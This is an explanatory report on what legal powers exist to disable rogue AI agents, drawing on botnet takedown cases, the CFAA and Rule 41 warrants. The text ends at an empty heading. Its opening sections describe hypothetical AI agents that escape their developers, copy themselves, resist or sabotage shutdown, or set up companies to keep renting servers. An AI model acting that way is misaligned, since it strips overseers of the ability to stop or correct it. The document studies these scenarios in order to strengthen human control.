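# Legal authority to disable rogue AI agents: what botnet takedowns would and would not permit

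## What a legal power to disable an AI agent has to settle

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts and networks. Disabling one means stopping it from running, by cutting its connections, halting it, deleting it, or removing its hardware or power. Legal authority to do this is patchy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. No American instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system already in operation. No court has ruled on an ownerless agent, meaning a running agent that no identifiable person or company owns, operates or answers for. The closest precedents concern botnets, the networks of infected computers that police, courts and companies have been disabling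 since 2010.

One participant in an online debate about escaped models described a model that has escaped the laboratory that built it and is running on a server rented from Amazon. If someone alerted the administrators, would they have the legal right to switch it off? The participant doubted it, because running on a rented server did not seem to be illegal for an escaped model. It was also unclear what anyone could do if the account holder was cooperating with the model.

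Others thought the shutdown would be the easy part. The authorities have familiar reasons to act against an agent that hacks, trades on inside information or threatens national security. A cloud company will move quickly against an account that doesn't pay for the machines it uses. Even a paying customer has little protection if the company decides that the publicity is bad or the payment networks start to complain. But the same people conceded that an agent that pays its bills, earns its money legally and behaves like an honest small business would be an awkward case. Amazon could defend leaving such an agent alone. One participant suggested that the agent might even own a limited liability company with no human involved and legally rent its servers through it.

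The two sides were mostly answering different questions. A company's freedom to drop a customer applies only to the company's own machines, and it does not give anyone else the power to force the company to act.

An AI agent usually has a part that can be switched off. Perez separates the model, which only produces output, from the program that turns the output into action. When a model is asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and the program holding the email account sends the message. That program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. Each of those controls belongs to somebody, so using them raises legal questions.

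Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where somebody could have stopped it but did not, the gap was mostly legal for informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, but mostly technical for agentic systems. This split is a rough indication at best, because whether a stop was feasible in an incident where none happened is a judgement call. Still, it is a reason not to expect too much from legal authority alone.

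### Botnets and the machines of innocent people

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software and directed remotely without their owners' knowledge. In the simplest design, the infected machines take commands from a control server. Whoever runs that server can make thousands of strangers' computers send spam, harvest passwords or install ransomware.

A botnet's design determines which machines a takedown has to reach, as two cases in the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) show. Cyclops Blink, which US prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, had a lower layer of thousands of infected network devices and an upper layer of fewer compromised devices that passed instructions down to them. The Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove the malicious software from the upper layer. This cut the operators off from the lower layer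 without investigators having to enter the devices in it. Kelihos was a peer-to-peer network, with control spread across the infected machines, so it had no upper layer to target. The FBI instead fed new routing information into the network until the infected computers communicated only with a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives traffic the machines would otherwise send to their controllers.

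In both cases the government acted on property whose owners had done nothing wrong and mostly didn't know that anything was happening. American search law was poorly suited to this because a federal magistrate judge could ordinarily issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. In 2013 the Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require action in all 94 districts at once, which it considered impossible to coordinate. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in effect since 2016, lets one judge issue a warrant to search computers remotely in many districts. For botnets, the investigation must concern the federal offence of damaging computers, and the damaged machines must be in at least five districts.

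Officers must also make reasonable efforts to notify the people whose machines they searched. Prosecutors have posted notices on the FBI's website and asked internet providers to tell their customers. They often ask the court for permission to delay notice.

Botnets became the model because they forced courts to work out when the state may alter a stranger's computer for the benefit of everybody else. An agent spread over many hosts (the cloud companies, data centres or private people on whose machines it runs) would raise the same problem. The analogy is weaker if the agent rented the computers it runs on, because botnet software gets onto machines through a crime committed by a person.

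### "Rogue" is a description

In ordinary use, a rogue agent is one operating outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. The word has no legal effect until a statute or a court gives it one. When promoting the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, Rep. Lieu's office spoke of clear federal authority to "shut down rogue AI models", but the word "rogue" does not appear in the bill's operative text. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a finding that a "covered incident", a defined term, had occurred.

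*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), already in force, defines a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The definition triggers a duty to report but gives no official the power to disable anything. A developer of the largest models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about such an incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

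Researchers use the word "rogue" more loosely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but not ones that would have been hard to remove. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "rogue replication" to mean agents copying themselves, acquiring computing power and continuing to run without authorisation, in an open environment where no party can enforce a shutdown.

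Even the related term "loss of control" has no agreed meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether control can ever be regained. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal was broad enough to include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which would describe much ordinary faulty software. Stix and colleagues worry that the confusion will encourage false alarms. These do little harm when the term is used only in a risk report, but much more when an order to disable a system depends on it.

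Four tests are in use:

1. Nobody can trace the agent to an owner, the situation that Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, treats as a problem of property law.
2. The agent acts against its instructions or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is the core of a "loss-of-control scenario" in the *AI Kill Switch Act*.
3. The agent resists shutdown, for instance by sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, which is a covered incident under the same bill.
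4. The agent does something unlawful or harmful, such as conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be extortion or theft if a human had committed it, to follow the California wording.

One agent can meet some of these tests and fail others. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter has no owner but is still lawfully doing exactly what its makers set it up to do. Conversely, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes authority over a system's behaviour from legal title to the system, and even from the practical ability to shut it down. On that view, a company can own an agent and be able to shut it down while nobody retains any authority over what the agent does.

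Fagan, a law professor, proposes assigning an owner to an AI agent that has none. If the code is on a physical server that one person or firm uses exclusively, that user would become the owner. If it is in a large provider's cloud, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would become the owner. The new owner could presumably then turn the agent off. No court has applied this proposal to an AI agent.

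### The legal tools

An injunction is a court order that requires somebody to do something or to stop doing it. A temporary restraining order is a short-lived injunction that a judge can grant before a full hearing, sometimes ex parte, meaning after hearing only the side that asked for it. In 2014 the Justice Department used statutes on fraud and illegal interception to obtain an order against the Gameover Zeus botnet. The order required several internet domain registries to block the domain names that controlled the botnet and redirect connections to a substitute server. The registries were not the wrongdoers, but they could act, and an injunction needs somebody to obey it. Private companies can also ask for injunctions. Microsoft did so against the Trickbot botnet in 2020, relying on computer crime law, intellectual property law and several torts.

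A search and seizure warrant authorises officers to do the work themselves. A judge must find probable cause, roughly a fair probability, that the property is connected with crime and is in the place the officers want to search. The warrant must specifically describe both the place and the property. Because there has to be an offence, an agent's strangeness or lack of an owner would not be enough.

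Forfeiture is the permanent loss of property because of its link to an offence. Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction. Civil forfeiture is an in rem action, a lawsuit against the property itself, so it is the obvious candidate when nobody can find a defendant. Forfeiture law can also support action early in a case. In 2018 the Justice Department relied on its criminal forfeiture powers for a warrant to seize a domain in a botnet's control infrastructure.

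An administrative order comes from a government agency and can do only what a statute authorizes. For example, in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The remaining tools don't require a judge or agency. A host can end a customer's service where the contract allows it. A company can also remove an intruder from its own network, as the AI platform Hugging Face did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke in during testing.

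### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The main American computer crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Under the CFAA, an agent's conduct can be part of a crime, and a person who disables the agent can also commit one.

One of the main offences is to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one outside the United States if its use affects American commerce. In practice, that covers any machine on the internet. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data, software or computer systems, even if the machine itself is physically unharmed.

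The statute does not define "without authorization". It defines only the related phrase "exceeds authorized access", which covers someone who is allowed to use a computer and uses that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

No court has applied these terms to the agent on the Amazon server, so this is analysis. If the agent pays for an account and does nothing to anybody else's systems, it is hard to find access without authorisation, or damage, in the mere fact that it is running, so the doubter in the online debate had a point. If it got the account with stolen credentials, or uses the server to break into other machines, the statute becomes relevant. A volunteer who finds the agent and deletes it remotely causes damage, because deletion impairs the availability of a program, and a good motive is not authorisation. Amazon's own administrators have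 a stronger legal position because the machines are theirs, although how far their authority extends into space that a customer has rented depends on the contract.

The CFAA has an express exception for "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but no equivalent for private defenders. The exception does not itself authorize an operation, so officers still need a warrant or some other legal ground.

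The statute's opening word, "Whoever", poses a harder problem, because every version of the damage offence requires a knowing or intentional act by someone. If no human directed the agent, it is unclear that anybody has committed the offence. The remote-access warrant for botnets is available only in an investigation of that offence, so the power that looks best suited to an agent on many machines may depend on finding, or at least plausibly suspecting, a person behind it.

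### Four questions for every case

The first thing to establish about any takedown is who acted, and whether they had the right to. The ability to stop a system is easily mistaken for that right. In one deployment that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. The second thing to establish is the legal ground, since a warrant, an injunction and a contract each have their own conditions. The third is whose machines were affected, because a deletion that can be routine maintenance on one's own server can be a federal crime on someone else's.

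The last question is who pays for damage caused by mistakes. The CFAA lets a victim sue over a violation within two years, generally if they can show losses of at least $5,000 in a year or a specified harm such as physical injury. A lawfully authorised police operation is not a violation, so an innocent owner whose system stopped working because of one would have to seek compensation some other way.

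## Court orders against unknown operators: Waledac and Coreflood

In February 2010 Microsoft set out to disable a botnet called Waledac without knowing who ran it. Waledac could send about 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Some advertised fraudulent products, while others carried software that stole personal information or added more computers to the botnet.

*Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015) explains why the botnet was hard to attack directly. The infected home computers sat behind firewalls, and the relays that passed them instructions kept changing address and hid the control servers. But the machines found one another through 273 domain names, a list to which Microsoft later added four. An American company, VeriSign, ran the registry that listed the names. If VeriSign removed them, the infected machines would stop receiving instructions.

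### Suing "John Doe"

On 22 February Microsoft sued 27 "John Does" in a federal court in Alexandria, Virginia. American lawyers use the name for defendants they can't yet identify, in this case whoever had registered the domains. Some of the registrations gave Chinese details that were probably false.

The complaint combined several kinds of claim:

- Under the CFAA, Microsoft alleged that the operators had entered its computers and its customers' computers without authorisation and damaged them.
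- Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, it alleged that they had intercepted email.
- Under the CAN-SPAM Act, which regulates commercial email, it complained of false headers and missing opt-outs.
- Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, it alleged that they had used the names Microsoft, Windows and Hotmail to mislead people.
- Under judge-made law, it claimed trespass to chattels (interfering with somebody's movable property), conversion (treating that property as one's own) and unjust enrichment.

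Microsoft could sue even though most of the infected computers belonged to other people, because the victims who can sue under the CFAA include companies that have spent money responding to an attack. A bystander who merely disapproved of the botnet would have had no such claim. According to *How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill, 2022), technology companies usually base their claims on the money they spend helping customers and strengthening their defences, on intrusions into their own servers or products, and on harm to their brands. Microsoft could point to all of these. Waledac altered Windows, and thousands of customers complained to Microsoft because they thought its products were at fault.

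Microsoft also needed secrecy, because operators who heard about the case could move the botnet to new domains. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a restraining order without notice if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable injury will happen before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain why the court should not require notice. Microsoft relied on a 1979 case about Louis Vuitton goods, in which the court allowed an order without notice because the defendant might otherwise dispose of the evidence.

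Judge Leonie Brinkema granted the order, and Fox News reported that the suit and the order were under seal. VeriSign had to lock the domains against changes, remove them from the master file computers use to find addresses, and preserve evidence. The domains were offline within 48 hours.

Microsoft told the defendants only after that. It served notice on the Chinese registrants within another day, emailed the addresses in the registration records and posted the court papers on a public website, with Chinese translations. It had also promised the court that it would send the papers through China's Ministry of Justice. No operator came forward, although someone using Russian internet addresses probed the website.

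Stephen Paluck, who owned debtbgonesite.com, one of the 277 domains, did come forward. He said he had handed control of it to a third person and knew nothing about the botnet. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped clean his computer. It also dropped another registrant from the suit once that business had shut off the domains the botnet was using. Microsoft had expected that some domains might belong to innocent people and had named extra Doe defendants to protect their rights, but Paluck could object only after the order had taken effect.

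The case ended in a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant never responds. In September 2010, Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* reported that a judge would recommend one and that the defendants would have 14 days to object. The final order, issued in October, required VeriSign to transfer 276 domains, which would end up with Microsoft. The court found Microsoft a natural candidate to hold them because it would pay for their upkeep, had the expertise to keep the botnet out and had no financial interest in them. *DNS Abuse*, a slide deck from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, puts the number of computers cut off from Waledac at 70,000 to 90,000. All of them were still infected because the order did not change the software on them.

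In 2011, when Microsoft took legal action against a botnet called Rustock, a judge asked Microsoft why a court could give orders to a company like VeriSign, which nobody had accused of anything. Microsoft cited the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Courts had already used the Act to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. The Rustock court granted the order, and US marshals, accompanied by Microsoft's lawyers and experts, then seized control servers on site.

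By Dwyer and colleagues' count, Microsoft had won orders in 24 such cases and taken over more than 16,000 domains by May 2022. The method is still in use. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) in Google's suit against 25 unnamed defendants over a botnet of more than ten million devices.

### Coreflood and the stop command

Cutting off the domains would not have been enough against Coreflood, a program that recorded what people typed and helped criminals empty their bank accounts. It had infected more than two million computers in nearly a decade. Each copy regularly contacted a control server for instructions. The Department of Justice explained when it announced its operation in April 2011 that if no server responded, the program kept running and collecting passwords. Stopping it therefore required a server that would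 respond.

The Justice Department sued 13 John Does in Connecticut. It seized five control servers and 29 domain names under criminal warrants, and replaced the servers with substitutes under a civil restraining order. When an infected computer requested instructions, a substitute server sent a command that made Coreflood exit.

The restraining order let the government send the command only to computers it reasonably believed were in the United States. The government could record an infected machine's internet address, the network port and the time of contact, but none of the machine's contents. Owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. To justify acting on the computers of people not suspected of any crime, the order cited "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement, including the government's community caretaking role. "Community caretaking" is a term from search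 law for police work done to protect people rather than to investigate crime.

On 13 April the substitute servers received nearly 800,000 requests from infected American computers. About ten days later the daily number had fallen by nearly 90%, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). A computer that restarted several times a day could send several requests, so the number of requests could exceed the number of infected computers.

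The stop command also does not account for the whole fall. Requests from abroad fell by more than 75% over the same period, although foreign machines never received the command. The government's explanation was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies caught up with it, and that victims were learning about the infection and cleaning their machines. The command mainly protected people while the cleanup went on. For example, a hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers out of 14,000 could investigate and repair them without data leaking out as it worked.

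The same channel could have carried a command to delete Coreflood altogether. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent swore that the bureau had successfully tested this on computers it had infected for the purpose, and that deletion did not affect users' files. But officials held back at first. Barry Greene, whose non-profit Internet Systems Consortium ran the substitute servers' network, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2011), "They didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit."

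The stop command was also temporary in practice, whereas a mistaken deletion would have lasted. Coreflood tried to start again whenever an infected computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command to keep it stopped.

The FBI later deleted the program only from the computers of victims who agreed in writing. The government told the judge that this consent made further court permission unnecessary. By June 2011 the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to some two dozen victims, none of whom reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security. The FBI then asked to switch off the substitute server, acknowledging that Coreflood would start running again on the machines still infected. It considered this tolerable because the criminals no longer had the domains, so they could not reach those machines or collect the stolen data.

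The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the operation "extremely sketchy". Some security specialists wanted the FBI to go further and clean up computers without asking the owners. In later operations, the government obtained warrants to delete software without the owners' consent, and did so.

### Why the government needed fraud or wiretapping

Two sections of Title 18 of the US Code supported the Coreflood order. Section 1345 lets the government seek an injunction against certain continuing frauds, and section 2521 lets it seek one against illegal interception of communications. Both applied because Coreflood captured people's banking passwords and its operators used them to steal.

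The government obtained the order without having to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. When the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2011) extended the order as a preliminary injunction, it found that the government was reasonably likely to show that the defendants were committing wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception. It also found that the owners and users of the infected computers were likely to suffer a "continuing and substantial injury".

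The Gameover Zeus order rested on the same two statutes because that botnet had also stolen from bank accounts, costing American victims more than $100 million. The Department of Justice sometimes knew little about the people it was suing. Its *Complaint* against the Avalanche network in 2016 identified the defendants only by online names such as "flux" and "flux2". In 2020 the Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* named a John Doe "a/k/a" the website address coronavirusmedicalkit.com.

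But a court might lack the power to grant the government this kind of injunction against the many botnets that don't defraud banks or intercept messages, such as those used to flood websites with traffic, harvest email addresses or break into more computers. In 2015 Caldwell, then head of the department's Criminal Division, described its proposed remedy in *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets*. Congress would allow injunctions against continuing hacking that affected at least 100 computers. The government would still have to sue and show that it was likely to win, and anyone bound by the injunction could ask the court to change or cancel it.

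Congress does not appear to have made the change. By July 2021, members had introduced a bill along these lines, the International Cybercrime Prevention Act, five times in roughly the same language. In May 2023, Microsoft's lawyers were still writing about what it would do "if passed," and there is no sign that it has passed since.

Oddly, a company that has suffered a loss can get an injunction for hacking alone, while the Justice Department has to show fraud or interception, or use another tool such as a search warrant.

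### Are these orders a misuse of the courts?

Lubin and Marinotti (2021) argue in *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* that Congress should not give prosecutors more of this power, because the private cases were themselves unsound. A temporary restraining order is supposed to preserve the status quo until trial, but in a botnet case no trial follows, and the order gives the plaintiff nearly everything it wants on the first day.

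Lubin and Marinotti also doubt that judges can check a long list of internet addresses when only one side is present. A judge has to weigh the harm to the plaintiff against the harm to everybody else, but the people who might describe the harm to others don't know about the hearing. Lubin and Marinotti add that courts have left a public policy question to a private company by letting Microsoft choose the targets and propose the remedies.

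They would have judges consider specific factors, such as the botnet's size and spread, the results of earlier takedowns and whether less risky measures are available. Courts could appoint independent experts, as the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance can. At the very least, they say, the data centres and hosting companies that receive the orders should have a chance to speak for their customers.

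Hogan-Burney, a Microsoft manager, and Ramsey, a litigator, defend the company's approach in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023). They object that the critics would leave victims unprotected while the world designs better institutions. They argue that judges have always adapted injunctions to new kinds of wrong, and that judges who can decide patent disputes about cancer drugs can understand a botnet. They say that Microsoft supports its requests with sworn evidence, spends months trying to identify the defendants and writes to them repeatedly, in their own language if known. They add that it checks its plans with governments and outside security experts before filing. They concede that one early operation cut off innocent users, but blame its execution rather than the legal method.

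They are right that these cases don't end with the temporary order. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), for example, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York made a preliminary injunction permanent, at least in part, almost 18 months after granting it. But this was another default judgment, so no opponent had tested Microsoft's evidence by the time the case ended. The critics have the better argument on this point, and Waledac supports them, because the court heard from Paluck's side only after his domain was gone. Some courts have partly remedied this by appointing a special master, an outside expert who checks each new domain before the plaintiff can take it.

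The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Sezaneh Seymour's *Civil Takedowns* in 2026. Seymour agrees with the critics that courts and litigants are improvising, but she wants more takedowns. For each case, the company suing must assemble tailored evidence and educate the judge from scratch, and the results are unpredictable. The company bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to the public, so only a few rich firms bring these cases.

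Seymour proposes a specialised federal court with a fast procedure and standard affidavits for the technical facts a plaintiff must establish. She also suggests two levels of proof, with less evidence needed for a quick, reversible measure than for a permanent one. The Coreflood takedown already worked roughly this way, since a court order authorised the temporary stop and deletion required written consent from the infected computer's owner. Two levels of proof would suit AI agents because in the first hours nobody may know whether an agent has escaped control or is doing what somebody asked.

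### When there may be no John Doe

These precedents would apply to an AI agent only by analogy. At the start of a case, an ownerless agent might look like Waledac. Suppose an agent is defrauding bank customers from a rented server and nobody knows who launched it. A bank could sue John Doe as the person responsible, and a judge would have little reason to refuse a temporary order just because the bank couldn't name him. The court in Alexandria never learned who the Waledac defendants were either. The lawsuit could also help settle whether the agent has an owner, because courts have given Microsoft six months to demand records from hosting companies, email services, domain registrars and payment providers.

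A John Doe suit is harder to bring when the evidence doesn't point to any person. John Doe stands for a person whose name is unknown, and American law does not treat software as a person, so an agent cannot be a defendant or lose by default. The Coreflood injunction rested on a finding that the defendants were probably committing fraud, which requires somebody who intends to deceive. If a small business launched the agent to do honest bookkeeping and then lost control of it, it is hard to say who had that intent. The CFAA's damage offences raise the same problem. A plaintiff who tells the judge that the agent is acting entirely on its own may therefore be offering the strongest evidence that it is dangerous, while also giving the judge the strongest reason to dismiss the case.

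One way around this is to sue someone for negligence, as Microsoft did in its 2011 case against the Kelihos botnet. The defendants included a Czech company that had issued web addresses to the botnet's operators. Microsoft argued that the defendants had a duty to prevent the addresses from being used for the botnet. The company agreed to disable the malicious addresses and check its customers' identities, so the case did not settle whether such a duty exists. A similar claim against an agent's last known operator, or against a host that kept serving the agent after a warning, would at least give the court an identifiable defendant. The claim would be much weaker against a host that did not know about the agent.

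Orders to registries and hosts would still work in practice. VeriSign could lock a domain without knowing who had registered it, and a cloud company can shut down a server whether its customer is a criminal, a careless business or nobody at all. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that American providers hosting malicious systems have uniformly insisted on a court order before acting. Legally, however, the All Writs Act only allows orders that support a case the court already has the power to hear. If the claim against John Doe failed because there was no such person, the orders to third parties would lose their legal basis too, unless the plaintiff had another defendant or another legal ground.

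The order would also have to target something that can stop the agent. Waledac's infected machines became idle without instructions, but an agent that already has a goal could keep running after losing its domain, much as Coreflood did when its servers stopped responding. The FBI could stop Coreflood because the program accepted commands from any server at the right address. An agent may have no such channel, or may ignore an unexpected command to stop.

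A better model is Microsoft's Trickbot order. It required data centres and hosting companies in six states to disable the servers at listed internet addresses, and let Microsoft give them new addresses as the operators moved. A similar order would require an agent's hosting company to switch off the machine the agent was running on. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere, a special master could approve each new target without a new lawsuit. But such orders can't compel companies outside the United States. Coreflood's domain providers in Singapore, Britain and Australia helped voluntarily.

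None of these orders could reach an agent that rents its server honestly and harms nobody, because the government would have no fraud or interception to stop and no company would have suffered a loss. The government's injunction powers might not even cover an agent that breaks into a few dozen computers without stealing or intercepting anything. The 2015 proposal would not have changed that, because it covered only cases involving at least 100 computers.

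## Warrants to alter infected computers: from the 2021 Exchange server operation to Gootloader

In April 2021 the FBI deleted malicious software from hundreds of email servers around the United States without asking the owners. It acted under a search warrant, so it did not have to show fraud or wiretapping, which the government had to show in the Coreflood case. One magistrate judge in Houston approved the whole operation, which no single judge could have done before December 2016.

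### How one judge came to cover the whole country

The old Rule 41 generally let judges issue warrants only for property in their own districts. The Justice Department complained in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* that the drafters had conceived this system in 1917 without considering crimes that happen everywhere at once.

The limit also caused problems when investigators did not know where a computer was. In 2013 the FBI asked a magistrate judge in Texas for a warrant to remotely search a computer it believed was part of a fraud. The judge refused. The search fell outside Rule 41 because the government could not establish the computer's location, as the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explains. Five months later, according to Lerner (2016), the Justice Department proposed amending the rule to cover both computers whose locations were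 hidden and malware spread over many districts.

The Supreme Court adopted the amendments in April 2016, and they took effect that December. Under the new Rule 41(b)(6), a magistrate judge in any district "where activities related to a crime may have occurred" can let officers "use remote access to search electronic storage media". The officers can also "seize or copy electronically stored information", whether it is inside the judge's district or not. Paragraph (B), which the drafters wrote with botnets in mind, sets three conditions:

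1. Officers must be investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA, the offence of damaging computers.
2. The machines must be "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization".
3. The machines must be in at least five of the 94 federal districts.

The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafted the amendment, described it as a rule about venue, meaning which court can hear a warrant application. The constitutional requirements for a warrant still apply, and the committee left courts to decide in later cases how specifically a warrant must describe a remote search.

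### What the FBI did to the machines

Exchange Server is Microsoft software that organisations use to run their own email. In early 2021 a group that Microsoft called Hafnium and believed to be working for the Chinese state broke into Exchange servers through previously unknown flaws. It left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return and send the server commands. Microsoft published a warning on 2 March, and other hackers then attacked servers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the FBI's affidavit, which cites reports of at least 60,000 compromised Microsoft customers worldwide.

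By the end of March some owners had still not removed the web shells. The FBI thought most of them never would, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill. It had the passwords to the shells, so its officers could log in to each one, copy it as evidence and use it to send the server a command that deleted only the shell. The warrant listed every shell by its location and barred any other copying or alteration. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. It had 14 days to act and could delay telling the owners for up to 30 days, but it finished within days. On 13 April prosecutors asked the court to unseal most of the papers.

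Iftimie (2021), in *No Server Left Behind*, wrote that the Exchange server operation appeared to be the first time the Justice Department had used criminal law powers to enter victims' own systems and remove malware on a wide scale. Earlier operations had mostly targeted the criminals' control servers or interrupted traffic to them. Iftimie, a former Justice Department official who is now a lawyer at OpenAI, also noted that the FBI had not repaired the flaws, so hackers could get back in.

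The FBI argued that an unauthorised web shell impairs the integrity and availability of the data and programs on a server, which is how the CFAA defines damage. The FBI did not have to show that any server had stopped working. Its later affidavits make much the same argument about other malware.

The FBI used the same kind of warrant against Cyclops Blink in 2022, and in May 2023 it obtained one against Snake. Russia's security service, the FSB, had used this program since about 2004 to steal documents and relay them through other people's machines. Snake was on hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries, but the warrant covered only eight. FBI agent Forry (2023) explained in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* that each copy obeyed only messages containing its own authentication code. The FBI had obtained the codes for the eight computers and written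 software that imitated Snake's operators. It first sent each computer a harmless message to confirm that Snake would respond. It then planned to order Snake to shut down and overwrite vital parts of itself.

The eight computers were in five districts, the minimum for the warrant. The FBI said it did not have enough specialists to visit every site at once, and that separate visits could have warned the Russians.

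Qakbot was far larger, with about 200,000 infected computers in the United States and 700,000 worldwide. Its operators sold access to ransomware gangs. Infected computers checked in every one to four minutes through a layer of relays, which were themselves victims' machines. In August 2023 the Justice Department (2023) applied for a warrant to take the botnet apart in stages:

1. The FBI would instruct the relays to replace part of Qakbot with an FBI module. The module contained a new encryption key, which would lock the operators out.
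2. The relays would then connect to an FBI server instead of the operators' servers.
3. When an infected computer checked in, the FBI server would tell it to download an uninstaller, which would detach it from the botnet.

This time the FBI put its own software, an uninstaller, on other people's computers. The uninstaller did not remove other malware that Qakbot had already installed, such as ransomware. The warrant covered any computer in the United States that was infected with Qakbot and in contact with the botnet's servers, without listing the computers individually.

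In December 2023 the FBI obtained a warrant against the KV botnet, and it made the warrant public the following month. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon were hiding behind hundreds of old Cisco and NetGear routers in homes and small offices. The manufacturers no longer issued security updates for these routers. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (2023), officers would use the malware's own commands to delete it and then take "limited, reversible steps" to keep it from returning. In a companion affidavit, the FBI said these steps included blocking the channels the botnet used. An owner could undo them by restarting the router, but doing so would leave the router open to reinfection.

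In February 2024 the Justice Department announced a more intrusive operation against routers infected with Moobot, which Russian military intelligence had taken over for spying. The FBI copied and deleted stolen data as well as malware. It also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management and temporarily collected routing information, but not the content of messages.

The most recent of these operations targeted Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through hacked websites. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), published on 12 November, reported that officials had removed the malware from more than 100 servers and seized American domain names. Since 2018 Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers and contributed to ransomware attacks that cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million. A court authorised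 the removal, presumably under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), because the operation resembles the one on the Exchange servers.

Many infected sites may remain. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026), a notice issued four days later, reported more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites as of October. The two figures are not directly comparable because one server can host several sites and some of the servers may be abroad.

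### Is deleting something the same as seizing it?

Rule 41(b)(6) lets officers search, seize and copy. It does not mention deleting files, changing settings or installing software. The government argues that deletion is a kind of seizure, but its explanation has varied between operations.

The Exchange operation is the easiest to defend. Officers copied each web shell and then removed the original, which preserved the evidence and deprived the hackers of their tool. Iftimie compares this to seizing narcotics in a drug raid. The comparison works less well for Snake, where the warrant equated the seizure of electronic information with "the transmission of commands that will disable the Snake malware". Sending a command without taking anything away is not a seizure in the everyday sense.

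For the KV botnet, the FBI argued that it was seizing the routers themselves. Because hackers had used the routers to commit crimes, they were instrumentalities that the government could seize even from innocent owners. The FBI relied on *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that officers may search the property of people they don't suspect. It also cited a 1984 decision that defines a seizure as "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of property. On this view, deleting software from a router and changing its settings is a seizure that a judge can authorise, because it interferes with the owner's possession.

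This argument is good support for requiring the FBI to get a warrant, but weaker support for the claim that Rule 41 permits every kind of interference a warrant might describe. The FBI's best evidence for that claim is a March 2015 report in which the rule's drafters expected investigators to be "remotely installing software" on many victims' computers. But the drafters were describing a way to search the computers and seize information, and did not discuss disabling anything.

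In *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, by contrast, Zeitlin (2015) argued that the government could do more to infected computers than it had so far and still not conduct a search or seizure. If so, the Constitution might not require a warrant for some of these operations. Without one, owners would be worse off, since no judge would review the plan beforehand. The FBI has taken the more cautious view in its affidavits.

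### The objections and the government's answer

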